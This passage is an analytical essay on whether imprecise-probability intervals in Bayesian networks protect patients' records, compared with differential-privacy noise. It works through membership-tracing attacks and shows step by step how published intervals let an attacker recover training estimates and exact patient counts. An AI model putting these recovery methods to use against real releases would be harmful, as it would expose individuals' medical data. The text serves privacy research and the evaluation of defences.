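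A single score for imprecise probabilities would have to reward both accuracy and precision in the right proportion. For exact probabilities, statisticians use strictly proper scoring rules, under which people expect the best score only if they report the probability they actually hold. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no such rule with real-valued scores exists for imprecise probabilities. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (2016), Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use this result to argue that Joyce can't keep both of his claims, that rational beliefs should be imprecise and that their closeness to the truth is what makes them rational.

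Even without a perfect way to score the answers, a hospital could report how wide the bounds are on the queries that matter to users, and how often they settle a typical decision. Only measurements like these could show how often the answers are useful, because the guarantee ensures only that they are never false. Rocchi and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage they claim over noisy networks is "primarily a qualitative property".

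### Ignorance or concealment

A user who sees only the published intervals can't tell how much of their width comes from scarce data. The width of each interval depends only on the ratio of S to N, so a hospital with 2,000 patients in the same proportions and S = 100 would publish the same intervals as the one with 200 patients and S = 10. At S = 2, the larger hospital's bounds on P(disease | positive) would be 0.609 and 0.616, so its mask accounts for about 98% of the published width. The clinic with 20 patients had no mask, and its bounds were almost the same as the hospital's published ones.

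If both rows of the test's table use the same S, the user can still infer from their interval widths, 0.250 and 0.056, that the hospital had almost six times as many healthy patients as ill ones. But the user can't tell from the intervals whether it had 30 ill patients or 300.

If the interval is wide because data are scarce, the hospital has no better answer to give, and the doctor should look for a larger study. If it is wide because of masking, the hospital could answer much more precisely, and it may be worth asking for access under a confidentiality agreement.

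The hospital could settle the matter by disclosing S, but users could then recover the training estimates, so Rocchi and colleagues want S kept secret. A publisher who adds noise doesn't face this conflict, because differential privacy still holds when everyone knows ε and the type of noise.

A partial disclosure might be enough. If the hospital states that it had at least 100 patients, users can work out from the interval for P(disease) that S is at least 5. People normally choose a smaller S to express ignorance, so users know that the hospital widened the intervals on purpose. The statement doesn't reveal the exact counts, but it does give an attacker a lower bound on the number of patients.

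### Survey respondents who may answer "don't know"

Respondents who conceal the truth in surveys on sensitive subjects also know it. In randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, a chance device determines whether each respondent answers truthfully or lies, with known probabilities. No single answer proves that a respondent has the sensitive trait, but the organiser can correct for the lies and estimate how common the trait is.

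Many people find the procedure confusing or object to lying, so they refuse to answer or ignore the instructions. *Local Differential Privacy for Belief Functions* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a third response. Respondents tell the truth with probability p, lie with probability q, and answer "don't know" with probability 1 − p − q.

Li and colleagues analyse this in two ways. In the version based on Glenn Shafer's work, "don't know" is a separate answer that the organiser sees, and the privacy loss ε is ln(p/q). In the version based on Walley's work, respondents can answer only yes or no, and 1 − p − q is the probability that they behave in some unknown way. The researchers then assume the worst case for privacy and, separately, the worst case for accuracy. The table applies their formulas to a survey of 1,000 people in which 15% have the trait.

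| | Truth | Lie | Remainder | Privacy loss ε | Standard error of the estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's method | 75% | 25% | None | 1.10 | 3.0 points |
| Remainder answers "don't know" | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.10 | 3.3 points |
| Remainder behaves in an unknown way | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.39 | 7.8 points |

Adding a "don't know" option makes the estimate less accurate at the same level of privacy. People with and without the trait are equally likely to answer "don't know", so these answers contain no information about the trait, and the organiser in effect loses a fifth of the sample. Li and colleagues find that the trade-off between privacy and accuracy worsens as "don't know" becomes more common, and that Warner's original method is the best of this family.

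A "don't know" answer damages the estimate less than a lie. If 60% of respondents tell the truth and the other 40% lie, the standard error is 7.8 points. Replacing half the lies with "don't know" reduces it to 3.3 points, but raises the privacy loss from 0.41 to 1.10, because a "yes" or "no" is then more likely to be true.

The case for the new option therefore depends on whether more people take part when it is offered. If a fifth of the answers are "don't know", the survey needs 25% more participants to make up for them. Li and colleagues hoped that people who dislike lying would be more willing to respond, but left testing this to future surveys.

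The protection also depends on chance deciding who answers "don't know". If respondents could choose that answer, and people with the trait chose it twice as often as others, the answer would be evidence of the trait. A hospital that used a larger S only for the variables it considered sensitive would have a milder form of the same problem, because the unusually wide intervals would show which variables those were.

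## How much privacy intervals give, compared with noise

A hospital that publishes intervals gives up precise answers to protect its patients, so the intervals should make it harder to tell whose records are in the data. Rocchi and colleagues adapt the usual tracing attack to credal networks, because the original needs a single probability for every entry in the tables and doesn't work directly on intervals.

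### An attack on intervals

The attacker has the same information as before, except that the hospital has published intervals. From all the networks the intervals allow, the attacker picks the one that makes the reference sample most probable and uses it in place of the training estimates:

L(x) = log [ P(x | best-fitting network) / P(x | reference estimates) ]

The rest of the attack stays the same. (The paper's formula for the best fit adds up the probabilities of the reference records, but its proofs need the sum of their logarithms, which is the usual measure.)

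With yes/no variables, the attacker can easily find the best-fitting network. For each parameter, the attacker uses the reference estimate if it lies inside the published interval, and the nearer end of the interval otherwise. In the running example, the registry's estimates were 0.12, 0.85 and 0.12, and we again assume they are correct for outsiders.

| Release | P(disease) | P(positive \| disease) | P(positive \| healthy) | Power at α = 0.05 |
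|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected network | 0.150 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 6.6% |
| S = 1 | 0.149 | 0.871 | 0.105 | 6.6% |
| S = 10 | 0.143 | 0.850 | 0.120 | 6.3% |
| S = 100 | 0.120 | 0.850 | 0.120 | 5.0% |

At S = 1, ill patients with a positive test still have the highest L, so the attacker names the same people as before and the mask has no effect at this error rate. At S = 10, only P(disease) differs from the registry's figure, so L depends only on whether someone is ill. At S = 100, all three intervals contain the registry's estimates, so L is zero for everyone and the attacker can only guess. With these figures, that happens from S = 50 upwards.

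Rocchi and colleagues chose the best-fitting network because a point picked at random from the credal set might describe some other group of people. Their choice gives the attacker more power than the midpoints of the intervals, which would give only 5.7% at S = 10. But it is an odd choice for tracing members, because tracing depends on the difference between the training estimates and the reference estimates, and the best-fitting network makes that difference as small as the intervals allow.

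### The theorem and its proof

The paper's main theorem is that, for any error rate α, this attack has no more power against the credal network than the original attack has against the hidden network. The theorem holds no matter how the hospital built its intervals, as long as the credal sets are separately specified.

The theorem covers only this attack. A hospital needs to know how well the best attack would do, and a weak attack on the credal network can fail even if a better one would succeed.

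The proof also applies only in the limit of large samples. For a fixed graph, C/n approaches zero in that limit, so even the attack on the unprotected network has little more power than guessing. The theorem is therefore least informative for the large samples its proof relies on. Rocchi and colleagues hope to obtain stronger guarantees by studying finite samples.

Another problem is the proof's step from averages to shares. The training estimates give the members' records the highest possible average log-likelihood, so the members' average L can't be higher under the attacker's best-fitting network. It doesn't follow that the share of members above a given threshold can't be higher either, because a lower average can go with a larger share, as in the running example at S = 10.

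| | Average L of members | Members with L above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected network | 0.0073 | 13.5% |
| S = 10 | 0.0038 | 15.0% |

In the unprotected network, only ill patients with a positive test have an L above zero. At S = 10, all ill patients do. The three ill patients with a negative test therefore count as members under the masked network and as outsiders under the hidden one. (Another theorem in the paper describes the two attacks as consistent, but only on average over the members.)

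The proof similarly argues that the attack on the credal network needs a threshold at least as high as the attack on the hidden network. However, masking can also shrink the highest values of L, which lowers the threshold. At α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.280 for the unprotected network and 0.174 at S = 10. The threshold can also fall in larger networks. For the network with 2,000 parameters and 1,250 records, the bell-curve approximation puts the unprotected threshold at 1.28, but intervals from 0 to 1 would make L zero for everyone, so the threshold would also be zero.

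The conclusion is still probably right for this attack. In the running example it follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, because the hidden network reproduces the hospital's table exactly and we assumed the registry is correct. At α = 0.12, an attacker with the masked network finds 15.0% of members by naming everyone who is ill. An attacker with the unprotected network finds 15.3% if they break ties at random. Larger networks leave out arrows and so do not reproduce the data exactly. For them, the experiment is the main support.

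### Attacks on random networks

Rocchi and colleagues ran the experiment on the same random networks they used to test the power formula. The networks had 10, 20, 30 or 50 variables. Each variable had at most three values, and the average number of parents per variable was two, three or four. For each network, they drew the training data and the reference sample 200 times from a population of 5,000 people. The attacker had to decide which of the 2,500 people outside the reference sample were members, as half of them were, at 30 error rates between 0.001 and 0.63.

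On average, the attack was never more powerful against the credal network than against the hidden network. Its average power was equal against both in some settings, and in the others the gap grew with S. In the more complex networks, at low error rates, even the highest power against the credal network in 200 repetitions was below the average power against the hidden network. More complex networks did not always benefit more from masking.

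Raising S from 100 to 1,000 added almost no protection, except for a small gain in the more complex networks. Rocchi and colleagues suggest that the privacy gain may have an upper limit. A simple explanation is that widening an interval has no further effect on the attack once the interval contains the reference estimate. The table gives the approximate probability that the interval contains it, for a training estimate of one third and a reference sample twice as large as the training data.

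| Training records in the row | S = 1 | S = 10 | S = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 2% | 19% | 93% |
| 15 | 17% | 78% | 97% |

At S = 100, most intervals already contain the reference estimate, even in the rows with the most data. This leaves the attacker little information to use, and raising S to 1,000 can remove only what remains. The plateau therefore shows where the best-fitting attack stops working. An attacker who used the intervals differently could still learn something at either value.

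The networks and records were artificial, and the attacker knew the correct graph. Rocchi and colleagues plan to test other attacks and real data.

### Getting the training estimates back

Rocchi and colleagues also examine whether an attacker can recover the hidden network from the intervals. They find that this is possible without further information when the intervals come from contamination, and possible if the attacker knows S when they come from the imprecise Dirichlet model. They therefore advise hospitals to keep S and the number of records secret, and suggest using a different S for each variable for extra protection.

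An attacker doesn't need S, however. In a row with N records, the lower bound for a value with count n is n/(N + S). The counts in the row add up to N, so the lower bounds add up to N/(N + S). Dividing one by the other gives

[n/(N + S)] / [N/(N + S)] = n/N

which is the training estimate. S cancels out.

At S = 10, the hospital publishes an interval of 0.143 to 0.190 for P(disease). The lower bound for "ill" is 30/210, and the lower bound for "healthy" is 1 minus the upper end, or 170/210. Their sum is 200/210, and 30/210 divided by 200/210 is 0.15. The other two rows work the same way:

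- P(positive | disease) = 0.675/(0.675 + 0.075) = 0.9
- P(positive | healthy) = 0.094/(0.094 + 0.850) = 0.1

At S = 100 the lower bounds for the disease are 30/300 and 170/300, and dividing the first by their sum again gives 0.15. Using a different S for each variable, or even each row, doesn't prevent this, because the calculation uses only one row at a time. It fails only for rows with no records, which have no training estimate to recover.

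This result also follows from the paper's own finding about contamination, since the two rules produce the same credal sets row by row.

Rounding does little to prevent recovery. If the hospital rounded the interval for P(disease) outwards to two decimals, it would publish 0.14 to 0.20. The attacker would calculate 0.14/(0.14 + 0.80) = 0.149. The error of 0.001 is far smaller than the estimate's standard error of 0.025, which is roughly the size of the differences that a tracing attack exploits.

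Once the attacker has recovered the training estimates, they can run the original attack. In the running example, its power is 6.6% at every S, including S = 100, where the best-fitting attack could only guess. For a network with 2,000 parameters and 1,250 records, the power would be about 35% however wide the intervals were. Honest users can recover the estimates too. At S = 100, the bounds on P(disease | positive) are 0.051 and 0.922, but anyone who recognises the rule can work out that the hidden network's answer is 0.614.

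Recognising the rule is not difficult. If a variable has three or more values, the imprecise Dirichlet model gives all the intervals in a row the same width, which few other rules would do. With only two values, the widths in a row are equal whatever the rule, but an attacker can compare rows. Under the model, a row with intervals of width w has N/S = 1/w − 1. In the hospital's release at S = 10, this ratio is 3 for ill patients, 17 for healthy ones and 20 for the disease table. The first two add up to the third, as they must if one S was used throughout, which would be a strange coincidence under any other rule. An attacker could also guess the rule, since standard software offers the model as a single command.

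### When the intervals reveal more than the hidden network

The published intervals can even contain information that the unprotected network leaves out. Dividing an interval's lower bound by its width gives n/S. For the four cells of the hospital's table, this is 2.7, 0.3, 1.7 and 15.3. The smallest whole numbers in the same ratio are 27, 3, 17 and 153, which are the exact counts.

This works if the hospital publishes enough decimals and uses the same S in both rows of the test's table, and if the counts have no common factor. A hospital with 2,000 patients and S = 100 could publish the same intervals, but only if all four of its counts were multiples of ten. In a large network, with hundreds of counts, a common factor is very unlikely, so keeping S secret doesn't even hide the number of patients. Rocchi and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows S can find the absolute frequencies.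 But attackers can often work out S themselves.

The widths also reveal how often combinations of parent values occur. Suppose a test result depends on a disease and a drug, and the graph has no arrow between the disease and the drug. An unprotected network contains the share of patients who are ill and the share who take the drug, but not the share of ill patients who take it. The interval widths in the test's four rows reveal that share, because they depend on the number of patients in each row. These extra statistics could help an attacker identify members, so a credal network can in principle be easier to attack than the network it was meant to protect.

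### Hiding the position of the estimate

The imprecise Dirichlet model is easy to reverse because it fixes where the training estimate lies in the interval. For lasting protection, even an attacker who knows how the intervals are built must be unable to work out that position from the end points.

One possibility is to place the interval at random. Suppose the hospital wants an interval of width 0.10 for P(disease). It draws a number u between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and publishes

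0.15 − 0.10u to 0.25 − 0.10u

If u is 0.3, the interval is 0.12 to 0.22. It is certain to contain the training estimate, so the guarantee on queries still holds. But the endpoints don't show where in the interval the estimate lies.

The attacker can still use the midpoint as a noisy estimate. Its error has a standard deviation of 0.10/√12, or 0.029, slightly more than the sampling error of 0.025. Noise in the training estimate should weaken the attack much as a limited reference sample does. If so, this parameter's contribution to the squared separation between members and outsiders falls by a little more than half. Random placement therefore reduces the leak but doesn't stop it, and the hospital has to account for the remaining leak when it chooses the widths.

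The hospital must also draw the interval's random position only once. If it published the same estimate ten times, each time with a new random position, the estimate would have to lie where all ten intervals overlap, a range only 0.018 wide on average.

A fixed grid avoids random numbers. With a grid of tenths, the hospital would publish 0.1 to 0.2 for P(disease). Any number of ill patients from 20 to 39 out of 200 would produce that interval, so nobody could calculate from it that there were 30. But P(positive | disease) is exactly 0.9, on the boundary between two cells. If each cell includes its lower end, the hospital would publish 0.9 to 1.0. Without one of the 27 ill patients who tested positive, the estimate would be 26/29, or 0.897, and the hospital would publish 0.8 to 0.9. Someone who knew all the other records would know for certain whether that patient was in the data.

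### Why fixed intervals are not differentially private

Differential privacy rules out this kind of certainty. Let M be a rule without random numbers, such as the grid or the imprecise Dirichlet model with a fixed S. Suppose that M publishes r for dataset x and something else for dataset x′, which differs from x by one record. Then

P(M(x) = r) = 1 and P(M(x′) = r) = 0

ε-differential privacy would require 1 ≤ e^ε × 0, which is false for every finite ε. A release without randomness that changes with even one record therefore has no differential privacy at all, however wide its intervals are.

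Canonne, Su and Vadhan (2024), in *The Randomness Complexity of Differential Privacy*, use the fact that every dataset must have the same set of possible results. They note that a rule that always gives the same answer satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0. For a credal network, such a rule would publish the interval from 0 to 1 for every entry, with a graph that doesn't come from the private data.

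Accurate private releases need some randomness, but not always much. The usual way to publish d counts uses a number of random bits proportional to d. Canonne and colleagues show that about log₂ d bits are enough on average, although the method that uses the fewest bits adds more error.

With the imprecise Dirichlet model, almost any record changes the release. At S = 100, the lower bound on P(disease) is 30/300 = 0.1000 with a particular ill patient's record and 29/299 = 0.0970 without it. An attacker who knows the other 199 records and S can calculate both numbers and see which one the hospital published. They would identify every member with no false alarms, whereas Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 would limit their power to 5.5% at a false-alarm rate of α = 0.05.

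These releases don't meet even the weaker guarantee, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, in any useful sense. The inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, so δ would have to be 1, and any release meets the guarantee at that value. Placing the interval at random does better but is still far from the usual standard. With the interval of width 0.10, removing one ill patient moves the estimate from 0.150 to 0.146. In about 4% of draws, the published interval contains 0.150 but not 0.146, so anyone who knows the other records can be certain that the patient was in the data. By comparison, the noisy network from the 2018 NIST competition used a δ of one in a billion.

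Few real attackers know everyone else's record, and a release that isn't differentially private can still be difficult to attack. The unprotected network in the running example isn't differentially private either, yet the tracing attack gained only 1.6 percentage points from it. But differential privacy also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. Masking has no comparable guarantee, so it has to be tested against each new attack.

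### Attackers who know how the variables are related

The attack by Oakley and colleagues on published averages shows how much an attacker can gain by making better use of the same release. Their attacker starts with even odds that the target is in the data, then compares how likely the published averages would be if the data consisted of the target and n − 1 random people with how likely they would be if it consisted of n random people. This comparison gives the probability that the target is a member. The random people come from a Bayesian network of the population, so the calculation accounts for dependencies between variables.

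Such an attacker doesn't need to know the population's network in advance. Oakley and colleagues also gave the attacker a small sample of other people's records, either with or without the correct graph. The following are the attack's AUC values on the Asia benchmark, compared with those of a likelihood ratio test that treats the variables as independent.

| Other people's records | Attacker also has the graph | Bayesian attack | Independent variables |
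|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 0.773 | 0.699 |
| 100 | Yes | 0.773 | 0.691 |
| 10 | No | 0.770 | 0.689 |
| 100 | No | 0.768 | 0.683 |

Ten records were enough, even for an attacker who had to learn the graph from them. The advantage was largest for strongly connected variables. On Sachs, a benchmark network of proteins, the AUC rose from 0.851 to 0.906 when the release covered a long path through the graph, but only from 0.827 to 0.856 when it covered variables at the ends of the arrows, which have little direct connection to one another.

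Oakley and colleagues used tiny private datasets with fewer records than attributes, which for Asia means at most 15 people. Exact calculation becomes slow as the number of records grows. The results don't show how much the method would add when a hospital has 200 patients or a network is learned from 1,250 records.

They also didn't attack intervals, and left the effect of noise to future work. But the same reasoning applies to a masked network. The attacker would compare how likely the hospital would be to publish these exact intervals with and without the target in the data. If the attacker's model includes the imprecise Dirichlet rule, only datasets with the right proportions can produce the intervals, so the calculation would recover the training estimates automatically. If the hospital places its intervals at random, the attacker can model that procedure too. A fair test of a mask should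 therefore assume, as differential privacy does, that the attacker knows the rule and lacks only the records and the random draws.

### Intervals and noise at the same level of privacy

To compare intervals with noise, we have to choose settings that protect patients equally well and then see which release gives better answers. Rocchi and colleagues included a program for this comparison in the code for their 2025 paper, but the paper doesn't report its results. The program uses naive Bayes networks. It adjusts the credal network and the noisy network until they are equally private, then measures how accurately each predicts the class.

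The outcome of the comparison depends on which attack defines "the same level" of privacy. In the running example, the best-fitting attack has a power of 6.3% at S = 10. Laplace noise at ε = 0.22 limits the power of any attack to α × e^ε = 6.2%, even if the attacker knows all the other records. We can then compare the two releases' answers about P(disease | positive), which is 0.614 in the hidden network.

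| | Credal network, S = 10 | Noisy network, ε = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's power at α = 0.05 | 6.3% for the best-fitting attack, 6.6% after recovery | At most 6.2% for any attack |
| Is it above 0.5? | Always "I don't know" | Right in about 88% of releases |
| Is it above 0.2? | Always right | Right in over 99% of releases |

On the question of whether the disease is more likely than not, the noisy network now scores higher even if an "I don't know" earns 0.80 of the credit for a correct answer. At ε = 0.1, the credal network scored higher under that rule. The comparison also favors the credal network because it judges the noisy network by a limit on the strongest possible attacker, but the credal network only by the result of a weak attack. A hospital that wanted to stop only the ordinary tracing attack could use less noise.

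The small example favours noise, however, because one table of four counts is enough for the whole network. If the hospital had to divide an ε of 0.22 among 20 tables, the noise on each count would have an average size of about 90 patients, and a network based on 200 patients would be useless. The width of an interval doesn't depend on the number of tables. Intervals could therefore be better for larger networks if they withstand recovery, though the hospital would give up a guarantee against all attackers.

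The most direct evidence comes from a second paper by the same three researchers, *Imprecise Probabilities for Privacy–Accuracy Trade-offs in Bayesian Networks* (Rocchi, Stella and de Campos, 2026). It formalises several ways to mask a network and several ways to attack the result, and studies how the amount of information leaked depends on both. It also compares credal naive Bayes models with the usual noise injection. According to the abstract, masking substantially reduces the attacks' success and allows fine-tuned trade-offs between privacy and accuracy.

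Testing several attacks addresses a major gap in the 2025 paper, whose theorem and experiment covered only one. The abstract gives no figures and doesn't mention recovery of the hidden network, so there is no reason yet to think that problem is solved. If the masks in the comparison fix the position of the training estimate, an attacker who rescales the lower bounds would still recover the hidden network, and the measured privacy would be too high. The comparison with noise would be much more meaningful with masks that don't fix that position, especially if the attackers know how the hospital built the masks.
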